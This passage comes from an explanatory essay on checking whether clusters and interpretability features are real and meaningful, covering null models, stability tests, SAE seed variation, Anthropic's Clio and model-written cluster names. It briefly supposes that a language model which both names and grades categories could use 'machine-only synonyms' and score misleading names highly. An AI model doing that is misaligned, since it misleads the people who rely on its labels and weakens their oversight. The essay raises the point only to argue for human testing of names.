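| Null model | Artificial data without groups replace the real data | The real groups score better than this sort of structureless data | The method finds equally good groups where there are none |
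| Resampling | The patients | No small set of patients determines the groups | The groups depend on who happened to be in the sample |
| New random seeds | The starting points | The method reaches the same answer from different starts | The stored groups are one of several answers the method could have given |
| Another algorithm | The rule for what belongs together | The groups are distinct enough that the choice of rule matters little | The groups reflect the rule, so someone must justify it |
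| Changed variables | The measurements | The groups do not rest on one or two measurements | The groups depend on which measurements the analysts included |

The evenly spread scores pass several of these tests. K-means splits them within one patient of the middle whatever the starting points, and it splits most random subsamples near the middle too. Only the comparison with the null model shows that the scores contain no real groups, so it makes sense to start with that test.

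### Null models and the silhouette

A null model is artificial data without the structure in question. The overseer chooses a score for how good a grouping is, runs the whole procedure on many sets of artificial data, and checks how often they score as well as the real data. With N artificial sets,

p = (1 + number of artificial sets that score at least as well) / (N + 1)

A common choice of score is the silhouette. For each patient, let a be the average distance to the other members of the patient's own cluster, and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The patient's silhouette is

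s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that the patient is much closer to their own cluster than to any other, and a value near 0 means that the patient is on a boundary between clusters. Analysts average the score over all patients. By a common rule of thumb, an average above 0.5 is reasonable and one above 0.7 is strong.

In the evenly spread data, the patient at 49.5 has a silhouette of only 0.02, but the average over all 100 patients is 0.62, which counts as a reasonable grouping by the rule of thumb. The analyst can compare this average with a null model by drawing 100 random scores between 0 and 100, clustering them and repeating this many times. The averages will also be around 0.62, so the original result is not evidence of real groups.

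Putting the artificial data through the clustering step is important. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) reports a silhouette of 0.318 for its groups of students, compared with an average of −0.122 for 100 random shufflings of the group labels. The p-value of 0.0099 is the lowest that 100 shufflings can give. But this test is very weak, because almost any clustering puts similar cases together and random labels do not. The evenly spread scores would pass it easily, with 0.62 against roughly 0. The students may well fall into groups, but this result is hardly evidence of it.

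The result also depends on how the artificial data are made. One option is to shuffle each variable separately among the patients, which keeps the spread of every variable but breaks all links between them. If the real data cluster more strongly than the shuffled data, the reason may be only that some variables rise and fall together, as many do in sicker patients. Another option is to draw from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same averages and correlations as the real data. The real data may cluster more strongly than this cloud only because some variables are lopsided or contain many zeros. A grouping is more likely to be real if it is stronger than those found in both kinds of artificial data.

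### Three clusters of Inka khipus

An audit from November 2026 used both null models. The Inka kept records on knotted cords called khipus, which nobody has fully deciphered. Contreras (2026), in *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus*, described 619 khipus by 27 measurements, such as the numbers of cords, knots and colours. The program UMAP reduced these 27 dimensions to a two-dimensional map, and HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN, found three clusters on the map.

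The average silhouette score was 0.817 on the UMAP map but 0.062 in the original 27 dimensions. UMAP is designed to keep near neighbours together and can create gaps that the original data lack, so distances on the map partly reflect the reduction in dimensions. An overseer who saw only the map and its score would have thought the clusters were very strong.

Contreras ran 1,000 artificial data sets of each type through the same two programs, and repeated the analysis after removing doubtful records.

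| Records | Number | Silhouette in 27 dimensions | p against shuffled variables | p against a bell-shaped cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 619 | 0.062 | 0.949 | 0.036 |
| Without empty records | 612 | 0.068 | 0.823 | 0.021 |
| Also without records missing 20% or more of cord twists | 467 | 0.192 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Also without 37 records from one contributor's account | 430 | 0.107 | 0.926 | 0.043 |

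On the full collection, about 95% of the shuffled data sets scored at least as well as the real one. The real data scored better than the bell-shaped cloud, but Contreras attributes this to the many zeros in the measurements. The only low value in the comparison with shuffled variables, 0.009, disappeared when the 37 records from one account were removed. Even on the map, where the silhouette score looked impressive, about 16% of the shuffled versions of the full collection matched it.

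The clusters mostly reflected how people had recorded the khipus. One cluster had no recorded cord twists, another had mostly unspecified twists, and the third had mostly twists coded "S". A simple decision tree given only which details were missing predicted a khipu's cluster correctly 91.4% of the time, compared with 71.6% for always guessing the largest cluster. The first version of the paper interpreted the clusters as types of khipu, and the second withdrew that interpretation. The pipeline had filled unrecorded values with zeros, and the same mistake would be easy to make with hospital records.

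### Why stable groups may still be arbitrary

In a resampling test, the analyst draws many random subsamples, perhaps 80% of the patients each time, clusters each one and measures how closely the groupings agree on the patients they share. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) explains that very small subsamples may destroy real structure and that very large ones make agreement trivial. Two 80% subsamples share about four fifths of their patients, so some of their agreement comes from clustering the same people twice.

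Von Luxburg also shows how k-means can be stable with the wrong number of groups. If there are three clusters, two of them close together, k-means with k set to 2 merges the close pair every time, because that gives a clearly lower inertia than any other split. The result is repeatable, but wrong if the purpose was to find all three. If the three clusters were equally far apart, no merger would be clearly best, and k-means would switch between them from sample to sample. Stability therefore depends on whether the method has one clear best answer, which is a separate question from whether the data have natural groups. Von Luxburg is more confident that instability indicates a bad grouping, and would not consider a completely unstable one at all.

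Consensus clustering, which cancer researchers use widely, clusters many subsamples of the data and records how often each pair of patients ends up in the same group. If most pairs are together nearly always or nearly never, the groups look stable. But groups can look stable even when the data contains none. If data points evenly fill a square, k-means with four groups keeps dividing them into nearly the same four quarters, because the square's corners keep the cuts from moving much, and consensus clustering then shows four clear groups.

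Simulations in 2014 had exposed this weakness, and John, Watson and colleagues (2020) developed a formal test to address it in *M3C*. They first confirmed the problem on simulated data with no groups, where the apparent stability kept improving as the number of clusters rose to ten, the most they tried. Their test simulates data from a single cloud with the same correlations as the real data, runs consensus clustering on it, and checks whether the groups found in the real data are more stable than those found in the simulated data.

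The test was applied to seven published data sets. In a lupus study and a breast cancer study, each of which had reported seven subtypes, no number of groups from two upwards gave a significant result. The lowest p-values were 0.15 and 0.27. The other five data sets did show structure, but the test favoured the published number of groups in only one of them. The stability of the lupus subtypes is therefore no evidence that they are real, although they may still be, since a small or noisy data set can hide real groups.

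Resampling can also reproduce an artefact. *Distance-based classification of samples of unequal sensitivity* (Vohl, 2026) simulated 180 pulsars (stars that emit regular pulses), giving each a random pulse shape and a different amount of noise. One widely used distance measure led the clustering to sort the pulsars largely by noise. The groups were then strongly associated, with p-values as low as 10⁻¹⁸, with a property that was unrelated to pulse shape but tied to brightness and so to noise. Resampling did not separate such artefacts from real relations, because every subsample contains the same noisy and clear observations and is sorted the same way.

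### Stable under resampling, different under another method

*Clinical phenotypes and risk stratification for limb-threatening outcomes in acute compartment syndrome* (Cheng, Feng and colleagues, September 2026) shows how far two of the tests can disagree. In this syndrome, pressure inside a limb cuts off the blood supply to the muscle, which can end in amputation. The study clustered 1,088 patients by 115 variables into five groups using k-medoids, a method similar to k-means that uses an actual patient as the centre of each group.

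Across 30 subsamples, each containing 80% of the data, the median adjusted Rand index (ARI) was 0.766, which suggests fairly stable groups. The ARI measures how well two groupings agree, with 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. It was only 0.293 for k-medoids with straight-line distance instead of the study's own measure, and 0.003 for hierarchical clustering, which builds groups by repeated merging. The average silhouette, which ranges from -1 to 1 and is higher when groups are better separated, was 0.070.

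These results are compatible because each test varies something different. Suppose 100 patients are spread evenly across age and severity, and the two are unrelated. One method gives slightly more weight to severity and always separates mild cases from severe ones, while another gives more weight to age and always separates young patients from old ones. Each method returns nearly the same groups from every subsample, but the ARI between the two methods is about −0.01. Resampling tests whether one method places its boundaries consistently, and when patients are spread evenly, different methods can each do so with different boundaries.

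The ARI of 0.003 probably exaggerates how much the two methods disagree. Cheng and colleagues used average linkage, a form of hierarchical clustering that often puts nearly everyone in one large group and leaves a few outliers on their own. Vohl left average linkage out of one comparison for that reason. Such a grouping has an ARI near 0 with almost any other grouping, so an overseer who sees a value this low should ask for the group sizes. The ARI of 0.293 is more informative because it compares two versions of k-medoids.

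Changing the variables had a similar effect. Cheng and colleagues were unsure whether three treatments (transfusion, steroids and intravenous fluids) had come before or after surgery, so they repeated the clustering without them. The ARI between the new and original groups was 0.203, although 112 of the 115 variables were the same. Yes-or-no variables can have a disproportionate effect on clustering because two patients who differ on one are a full unit apart on it, while two lab results scaled from 0 to 1 usually differ by much less.

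Failing these two tests does not always count against a grouping, because two methods or two sets of variables may define a group differently, as in Hennig's examples. In that case, the analysts need a reason for their choice that does not depend on the result. Cheng and colleagues say that they chose five groups partly because five were easy to interpret, and that six were slightly more stable. They describe the groups as exploratory patterns rather than biological subtypes.

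Chang and colleagues recommend extending these checks to the preparation of the data. The analyst lists the reasonable ways to filter variables, handle outliers and fill in missing values, then reruns the whole analysis many times, choosing among them at random each time. For the sepsis patients, an overseer could then report how often any given pair of patients ends up in the same group, which is easier to act on than a single ARI.

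### Features that change with the random seed

The same problem affects the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE's weights start as random numbers, and a different random seed can lead to different features after training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured this by training SAEs that differed only in their seed.

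The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm to pair the features of two SAEs one-to-one with the highest average cosine similarity. This measure is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Each feature has one direction for detecting a pattern and another for rebuilding the activity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner for both directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

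Two seeds of an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features. For a smaller SAE on a smaller model, two seeds shared 42%. Even across nine seeds of that smaller SAE, about 35% of a typical run's features appeared in no other run.

A clear meaning did not guarantee that a feature would reappear. In one run, a feature responded to abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written explanation of it scored 0.865 out of 1 for picking out the right texts. Its closest match in the other run responded to fragments of longer words, often in other languages. An auditor with only the SAE from the other run would probably not have listed the first feature.

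Small SAEs can be much more repeatable. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, trained an SAE with only 15 features on a reasoning model's activity, averaged over each sentence. On average, 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched across five seeds. An SAE this small has to capture the broadest patterns in the data, and there are few good ways to do that, whereas an SAE with 131,000 features can divide the same patterns in a great many ways. But a small catalogue loses detail, since 15 features cannot separate sepsis from other infections and also cover everything else in a hospital's letters.

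Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied features that fail to reappear from one training run to the next. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2, an older language model. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in no more than 5% of them. The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same subspace, which is the set of all points that can be reached by combining their directions.

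For example, suppose that one SAE learns three features that point at 0°, 120° and 240° in a plane, and another learns three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can rebuild any point in the plane from positive amounts of its features. But the closest features across the two sets are 60° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match, even though the SAEs differ only in how they divide the same plane.

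Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with known features. The SAEs recovered 80 independent features almost perfectly in every run. The other 20 lay in one plane, and the SAE features corresponding to them reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A shared subspace is therefore enough to cause instability, but it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

They also trained SAEs on an untrained version of GPT-2 as a rough null model. Automatic explanations of those features could still score well, but few of the features reappeared across seeds, so checking repeatability revealed a problem that was not visible in the explanation scores.

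This makes an auditor's conclusions about any single feature from a single SAE unreliable. If no feature for ethnicity appears in the catalogue, another seed might produce one. If an engineer blocks feature 2,117, the information may remain in several neighbouring features. Before relying on a feature, the auditor should check whether it returns in several SAEs trained with different seeds. If it does not, it is better to examine the whole subspace by removing that part of the model's activity and seeing how the output changes. Individually, unstable features usually matter less than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones activate, and the model's predictions still worsened much less. However, that result is an average over ordinary text, and a rare feature may matter a great deal to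 the few patients it concerns.

### Whether a useful grouping has to be natural

Many practitioners would reply that these tests set the wrong standard. Clothing sizes and age bands are useful even though people do not fall into natural size or age groups. A hospital could split the evenly spread scores at 50 to decide who sees a specialist first, without believing in two types of patient. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard SAE features as a practical way to divide up a model's activity rather than a list of the features it truly uses.

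The reply is sound, and it means that failing a null-model test should not automatically rule a category out. But it relies on a different claim, that the grouping helps with some stated task, and that claim also needs evidence. Such evidence can be hard to interpret, as the compartment-syndrome study shows. Cheng and colleagues trained models to predict muscle death and amputation, with and without the five groups, and tested them on 387 patients from other hospitals. They compared the models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. Adding the groups left the AUC at 0.989 for muscle death and raised it from 0.937 to 0.959 for amputation.

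The amputation model that used the groups did better, but the groups, which had already failed two tests, may not be the reason, because the two models used different learning algorithms. Only 42 of the 387 patients had an amputation, and in an earlier check on patients from the original hospitals the groups made almost no difference (0.936 against 0.937). When Cheng and colleagues repeated the work without the three doubtful treatment variables, the clustering gave largely different groups, but the advantage was nearly as large (0.934 against 0.953). If the groups did help, these five do not seem to have been essential.

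A grouping's usefulness should be compared with that of the measurements it came from. Cutting a score at 50 treats a patient at 51 like one at 99 and unlike one at 49, so a program that can use the score itself will often do better. Groups make more sense where staff have to choose between a few fixed options, such as two wards. The hospital should then set the boundary as it would any other threshold, by weighing what happens to the patients on each side of it, and give no special weight to the point where k-means happened to cut.

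## Working out what a category means

A category can pass the earlier tests even if nobody knows what its members have in common. In the sepsis example, Group 2 still has only a number for a name, and a doctor will want to know what the group is if it changes the advice for a patient.

An auditor can work towards a name in five steps:

1. Read the records of central members (those nearest the centroid), borderline members (those almost as near to another centroid) and members picked at random.
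2. Compare the category with the nearest other one.
3. Fit a small decision tree that reproduces membership, and report how often it agrees.
4. Propose a name, with a sentence on which cases it includes and excludes.
5. Test the name on cases that nobody used to choose it.

The members nearest a category's centroid fit its pattern best, so reading only those makes the category look more uniform than it is. Suppose that all 20 patients nearest the centroid of group 2 have kidney failure, but only 11 of 20 random members do. An auditor who read only the central records would label the group "kidney failure" and be wrong about nearly half of its members.

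Other shortcuts for picking examples have the same problem. In *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025) gave a language model only the titles of the most cited papers in each cluster. Its labels were too vague more often, mostly because those papers were not typical of their clusters.

The comparison in step 2 prevents choosing a name that fits more than one group. If average creatinine is 3.1 in group 2 and 3.0 in group 3, "kidney failure" may describe both groups, so it does not distinguish them. If average bilirubin is 4.2 in group 2 and 0.9 in group 3, group 2's name should mention the liver.

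### Surrogate trees

A decision tree sorts cases by a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether creatinine is above 2 and then whether bilirubin is above 1.5. Analysts usually train one to predict an outcome. Here the auditor trains it to predict the group number, so that it acts as a readable substitute, or surrogate, for the clustering rule. The auditor then tries it on patients who played no part in the training:

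agreement = patients whom the tree and the clustering put in the same group / all patients tested

The agreement figure means little without a comparison. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test patients belong to group 2, and that the tree puts 90 patients in the group, 65 of them correctly. It wrongly includes 25 patients and misses 35, so the agreement is 94%. But a rule that never put anyone in group 2 would agree 90% of the time. The tree also misses more than a third of the group. The auditor should report all of these figures.

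A larger tree agrees more often but is harder to read, and some simple categories need a surprisingly large one. Suppose patients are spread evenly over a liver score and a kidney score, each from 0 to 1, and a group contains everyone whose liver score is higher than their kidney score. The group's boundary is a diagonal line. K-means boundaries are often diagonal too, because they lie halfway between two centroids. The tree asks about one score at a time, so it can only approximate the diagonal with steps. It can reach 75% agreement with one question per patient, 87.5% with two and about 94% with three. Yet a person can define the group exactly in half a sentence. A category may therefore have a simple description even if a small tree has low agreement with it.

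When lab results rise and fall together, two decision trees that start from different results may agree with the clustering equally well, and even high agreement doesn't show why those patients belong together.

Decision trees also need variables that a person can understand. A rule such as "the 212th number of the embedding is above 0.3" doesn't explain what a category means. For scans, some methods can show which pixels make two images count as similar. For text, auditors increasingly ask a language model to propose a name for the category.

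### Testing names that a language model wrote

In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025) used the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to name 64 clusters of web text, so that they could find out which subjects were rare in speech recordings. For each cluster, they gave the model some texts from near the centre and some counterexamples from neighbouring clusters. The model wrote a short title, a description, and criteria for what to include and exclude.

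They then ran a held-out test. A language model judge received the titles and descriptions of all 64 clusters, plus one text that had not been used to produce them, and had to pick the text's cluster. It was right 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing.

The test measures whether the names carry enough information to place new texts, but it does not show why the judge misplaced the other 44%. The names may be vague, the clusters may overlap, or the judge may be poor at the task. An auditor can partly separate these causes by giving the judge example texts from each cluster instead of names. If accuracy stays near 56%, better names probably won't help much. The average can also hide a few clusters whose names fail completely, so the auditor should ask for each cluster's accuracy.

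A high score also doesn't show that the clusters are natural. K-means divides the evenly filled square from the stability tests into four quarters. Anyone could name them "top left", "top right" and so on, and a judge using those names would almost always put new points in the correct quarter.

Murray and colleagues tested names on people. They clustered 15,000 papers in each of four fields and produced two labels for every cluster: a list of 12 distinctive terms, and a short phrase from a version of ChatGPT. Annotators saw the titles of prominent papers and journals from a cluster and chose among four labels. The three wrong ones came from random clusters in the same field, so guessing would score 25%. The results cover 50 clusters per field:

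| Field | Correct with lists of terms | Correct with written phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Plant biology | 70% | 78% |
| Cancer research | 90% | 82% |
| Artificial intelligence | 92% | 90% |
| Psychology | 94% | 82% |

In plant biology, two annotators labelled the same 50 clusters and chose the same label for 38 of them. This measures agreement, not accuracy, since both people may pick the same wrong label. It shows roughly how much the result depends on who does the labelling. Both annotators also co-wrote the study, and doctors or members of the public might do worse.

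These scores are much higher than 56%, but they come from an easier test. Suppose that 64 names fall into 16 subject areas of four names each, and that a judge can recognize the right area but cannot tell the names within it apart. This judge would score 25% when choosing among all 64 names, and about 93% when choosing between the right name and three random ones. In a hospital, the wrong options should come from the groups nearest the right one, because staff can already tell sepsis with liver failure from a broken hip.

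People can also pass such a test without understanding the topic. The annotators said that when they were given lists of terms, they mostly looked for a word that also appeared in the titles. For example, "abscisic acid", a plant hormone, appeared both in one cluster's list and in the title of one of its papers, so someone who had never heard of the hormone could still answer correctly.

### Clio, a working system

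Anthropic built a complete system of this kind, called Clio, to learn how people use its Claude models without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, in *Clio*, describe the steps:

1. **Facets.** Clio records several attributes of each conversation, called facets. A program counts the turns, and a language model identifies the language and summarizes what the user wanted.
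2. **Embedding.** Another model converts one of the written facets, such as the summary of the request, into an embedding.
3. **Clustering.** K-means groups the embeddings, often into thousands of clusters.
4. **Naming.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
5. **Hierarchy.** K-means and Claude together arrange the clusters under broader headings. An analyst can start from a few dozen topics on a map or a tree and move down to the details.

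The researchers estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

The clusters depend heavily on the question used in Clio's first step. If the question is about the topic, two conversations about tax end up close together. If it is about the user's style of prompting, they may end up far apart. Whatever the summary leaves out cannot affect the clusters or their names. The researchers also say that k-means works well here even though conversations form a continuous range rather than separate groups, so the clusters are better thought of as regions of that range than as natural kinds.

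Four privacy checks run alongside these steps. The model leaves private details out of the summaries and then out of the cluster descriptions. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts. Finally, a model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private. In a trial on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The auditor had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. The size limit also removes rare uses, including any that are dangerous. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore drops the size limit and the final check, and restricts who can see the results.

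Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's accuracy by hand and on synthetic conversations:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| 200 summaries of conversations | 96% accurate |
| 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters | About 97% clearly belonged |
| Titles of clusters from ordinary conversations | 99% accurate |
| Titles of clusters from conversations flagged as harmful | 96% accurate |
| 19,476 synthetic conversations on 20 ordinary topics | 94% filed under the right topic (5% by chance) |
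| 19,488 synthetic conversations on 18 harmful topics | 84% filed under the right topic |

Claude wrote the synthetic conversations in 15 languages, from topics that the researchers had chosen. Accuracy on the ordinary topics was above 92% in every language. Clio formed the detailed clusters itself, but then only had to assign each one to a topic from the researchers' list. The 94% result therefore shows that Clio's clusters rarely mix topics, but not that Clio would have come up with those topics itself.

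When Clio also generated the broad headings, the researchers judged the results by eye and found most of them sensible, but Clio had put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Real conversations are also messier than synthetic ones. In the manual review, summaries failed mainly on long conversations that covered several topics.

Clio has found patterns that no single conversation would reveal. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same subject. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, found a coordinated spam network and removed it. According to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter public account, Clio's output did not trigger enforcement automatically. Staff looked at the accounts in a cluster and decided what to do. That seems a sensible rule for a hospital too,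 at least until somebody has tested the cluster names on the patients they will affect.

### Later work on making names more specific

The manual review compared Clio's titles only with the members of their own clusters, so it could not show whether a title would fit a neighbouring cluster equally well. *COMPREHEND* (Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems that cluster texts first and name the clusters afterwards tend to produce names that are too general. A cluster may contain such varied texts that no informative name fits them all.

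One method alternates between grouping user requests and describing what they share. It pairs the most similar requests, and a language model writes the most specific request that both members of a pair have in common. The method then pairs these shared requests and repeats the process until one remains. The model must leave out any detail that appears in only one member of a pair, because that detail would make the description false for the other.

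They score the results in three ways:

- **Faithfulness:** how much of the description holds for a member.
- **Informativeness:** how much of a member's important content the description keeps.
- **Specificity:** how much better the description fits members than similar non-members.

The other two scores are necessary because a description such as "solving a problem" is faithful to nearly everything. On a sample of 256 real user requests, scored by a language model, faithfulness rose from 22.6 out of 100 with an older method that clusters first to 41.7, and informativeness rose from 16.3 to 39.1. Even the better descriptions evidently included a good deal that was not true of individual members. A hospital could have doctors judge a name for group 2 on the same three scores.

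### Why a fluent description is weak evidence

Language models can write a plausible name for almost anything. An auditor can see this by dividing the sepsis patients into four random sets and asking a model to name them. The names will probably sound reasonable, but in a held-out test they should do no better than the 25% expected by chance.

Features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are harder to check, because their descriptions can do well in a held-out test and still reflect nothing the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of the same models whose learned weights they had replaced with random numbers, which made the copies useless for predicting text.

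A language model described 100 features from each SAE after reading texts that activate them. To score each description, the model later read texts with certain words marked and used the description to judge whether those were the words that activate the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored noticeably lower in the smallest.

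This is probably because a random network still responds to the same word in much the same way each time, so an SAE can find a feature for the word "kidney". The explanation "the word kidney" will then be fluent, correct and highly predictive, but it describes the text rather than anything the model learned in training. A control by Heap and colleagues supports this account. They gave every occurrence of a word a new random embedding, so that repeated uses of "kidney" no longer shared one, and the scores fell almost to chance.

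To separate word detectors from more abstract features, they measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different words. If p_w is the share of the activation that falls on word w, the spread, or entropy, is

H = −Σ p_w × log₂ p_w

A feature that activates only on "kidney" has an entropy of 0, and one that activates equally on eight words has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose towards the later layers in the trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, and stayed low in the random models. But it was also high in the control with fresh random embeddings, where features activated on words with nothing in common. Neither the explanation score nor entropy is enough alone, so the most convincing features are those that have a high-scoring explanation and respond to many different words.

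The problem does not affect every model. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanation scores did separate a trained one-layer language model from a random one, and other work in which SAEs found much more structure in trained chess models than in random ones. An auditor cannot know in advance which case applies, and should therefore report an explanation score next to several baselines:

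- the score for the same procedure on a randomized copy of the model
- the score when the inputs are noise
- the score of the best single word or measurement as a predictor of the feature
- the score when the judge receives the description of a neighbouring feature instead

In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) propose looking up similar examples as a stricter baseline. They stored 26 million samples of a model's activity, each with the text that produced it. To interpret a new piece of activity, a language-model agent finds the most similar stored samples and guesses what concept their texts share. It then subtracts that concept from the activity and searches again for the next one.

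On legislative summaries and Wikipedia passages, this method covered roughly 1.6 to 1.9 times as many of the main concepts as an SAE or a language model trained to answer questions about activity. Its concepts were also more specific, while the SAE's descriptions were often generic. The method needs relevant examples. It did badly on the legislative summaries until the researchers added some legal documents, so an auditor of hospital letters would need a store of such letters. But if the auditor learns no more from an SAE's description than from a handful of similar letters, the SAE has added little.

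### Chess concepts that grandmasters learned from examples

All of these methods assume that some human phrase fits the category. The best evidence about categories that no phrase fits comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

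They began with positions where the final AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version preferred different moves, since these probably depend on something that the program learned late. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the line of play that it chose with lines that it rejected, and assumed that some concept explained the choice. They represented the concept as a list of numbers v, one for each number in the network's activity at a given layer. They then looked for the v that solves

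minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_p|, subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at each step

Here z⁺ is the network's activity for a position in the chosen line, and z⁻ is its activity for the matching position in a rejected line. The product v · z multiplies v and z number by number and adds up the results to score how strongly the concept is present. The constraint requires the chosen line to score at least as high as the rejected one at every pair of positions. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality reverses. Minimizing the sum pushes most of the numbers in v to zero, which keeps the concept simple.

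This procedure yields many candidates, and most are useless or familiar. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

1. **Teachability.** They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one on the concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A concept passed if this helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
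2. **Novelty.** They checked whether patterns of activity from AlphaZero's own games could rebuild the concept more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated a concept. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and tried again with other positions. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves on the second attempt. In one example, most players would capture a pawn on the side of the board where most of the play is happening. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side. The concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break the usual rules of good play, which may be why they have no names.

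Four players is a small sample, and practice on any difficult positions might have helped them. The score also measures agreement with AlphaZero, so a player could improve by learning to predict its moves without understanding the reasons for them, though the grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood the plans. The grandmasters were also among the best players in the world, so it is unclear whether an ordinary club player, or a junior doctor at the hospital, could learn as much from examples alone.

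### Inventing a word and asking the model what it means

Another option is to give the category a new word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added invented words to Gemma, a small open language model from Google. They left the model unchanged and trained only the new word's embedding. In each of the 2,100 training examples, a user asked a question and requested the new kind of answer, and the reply showed the intended behaviour, such as flattery or a one-sentence answer.

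They scored each word by how much of the gap it closed between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples:

gap closed = (result with the word − normal result) / (training examples − normal result)

Replies normally averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training examples for the one-sentence concept averaged 1.2. A new word that brought the average down to 22 would have closed half of that gap. Across seven concepts, the new words closed 92% of the gap on average.

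The researchers then asked Gemma what each new word meant and tested each answer by substituting it for the word. A long description, which a second model compiled from Gemma's replies to a questionnaire, closed 83% of the gap on average. The first synonym Gemma offered closed only 25%.

For the one-sentence concept, one of the synonyms was "lack". No English speaker would guess that "a lack answer" means a short one, but asking for one cut Gemma's replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median reply from Gemini, a much larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym. If a language model both names categories and judges the names, it might use words in this way and give high scores to names that mislead people. The final test of a name should therefore involve the people who will rely on it.

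A description can also have the right effect without being accurate. One of the new words stood for incorrect answers. Its long description was an instruction to reply with random words or characters, leave sentences unfinished and perhaps refuse altogether. Using this description closed 127% of the gap, because gibberish is even more wrong than the training examples. A person who read it would expect nonsense and might not notice a fluent answer that was false.

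The researchers chose most of these concepts and could already describe them, so the results provide little evidence about categories that nobody can put into words. One harder case was a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. People have no obvious term for that quality. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when given the new word, compared with 28% when given a few examples instead. The word lets people control the behaviour, but they still can't say what makes those answers more probable.

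### When a category predicts well but resists description

Suppose group 2 predicts death better than any score the hospital has, but no name for it passes a held-out test. One could argue that staff understand the group well enough because they know what it predicts. Doctors also recognize at a glance some conditions they would struggle to describe.

The chess study supports part of this defence, because the grandmasters could apply concepts that had no name. But they showed this by choosing moves in positions they had not studied, and the hospital could give its doctors a similar test. Each doctor studies 30 members of group 2 and 30 other patients, then sorts 50 new patients, half of them from the group. Someone guessing would get 33 or more right less than 2% of the time. Doctors who do that well have learned something real about the group and mainly lack a word for it.

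If the hospital's staff cannot work out what a group means, they know only its track record. A group based on the severity of illness and a group based on one ward's habit of ordering extra tests might predict deaths equally well for years. Only the second would fail when the ward changed its habits, and nobody would see the failure coming. It seems wrong to call that understanding, even if the predictions are good. Whether the track record justifies using the group anyway is a separate decision, which depends on what happens to patients when the predictions are wrong.

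## Checking whether a category rests on artefacts in the data

An artefact is a pattern that comes from how people collected the data and not from the patients. A group rests on an artefact if, for example, it follows one ward's habit of ordering extra tests. Text printed on X-rays, differences between scanners and gaps in the records can also create artefacts. Repeatability tests can miss them, as resampling did with the simulated pulsars.

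### The Clever Hans effect

Researchers call it a Clever Hans effect when a model gets the right result from an irrelevant cue. According to heise online's *Smart Hans effect*, Hans was a horse that could tell from his trainer when to stop scraping his hoof, which made him seem able to do arithmetic, and the trick did not work without the trainer.

A good test score does not rule out reliance on an artefact, because the test data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same cue. Suppose that at one hospital, 90 of 100 scans of infected patients have a printed label, compared with 10 of 100 scans of healthy patients. A program that responds only to the label is right 90% of the time there, on both old and new scans. At a hospital that prints no labels, it misses every infection because it classifies every scan as healthy.

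The problem is harder to notice with clusters because there are often no correct labels to score them against. If most members of a group turn out to be infected, staff may well conclude that the software has detected the infection.

### Splitting a distance into its parts

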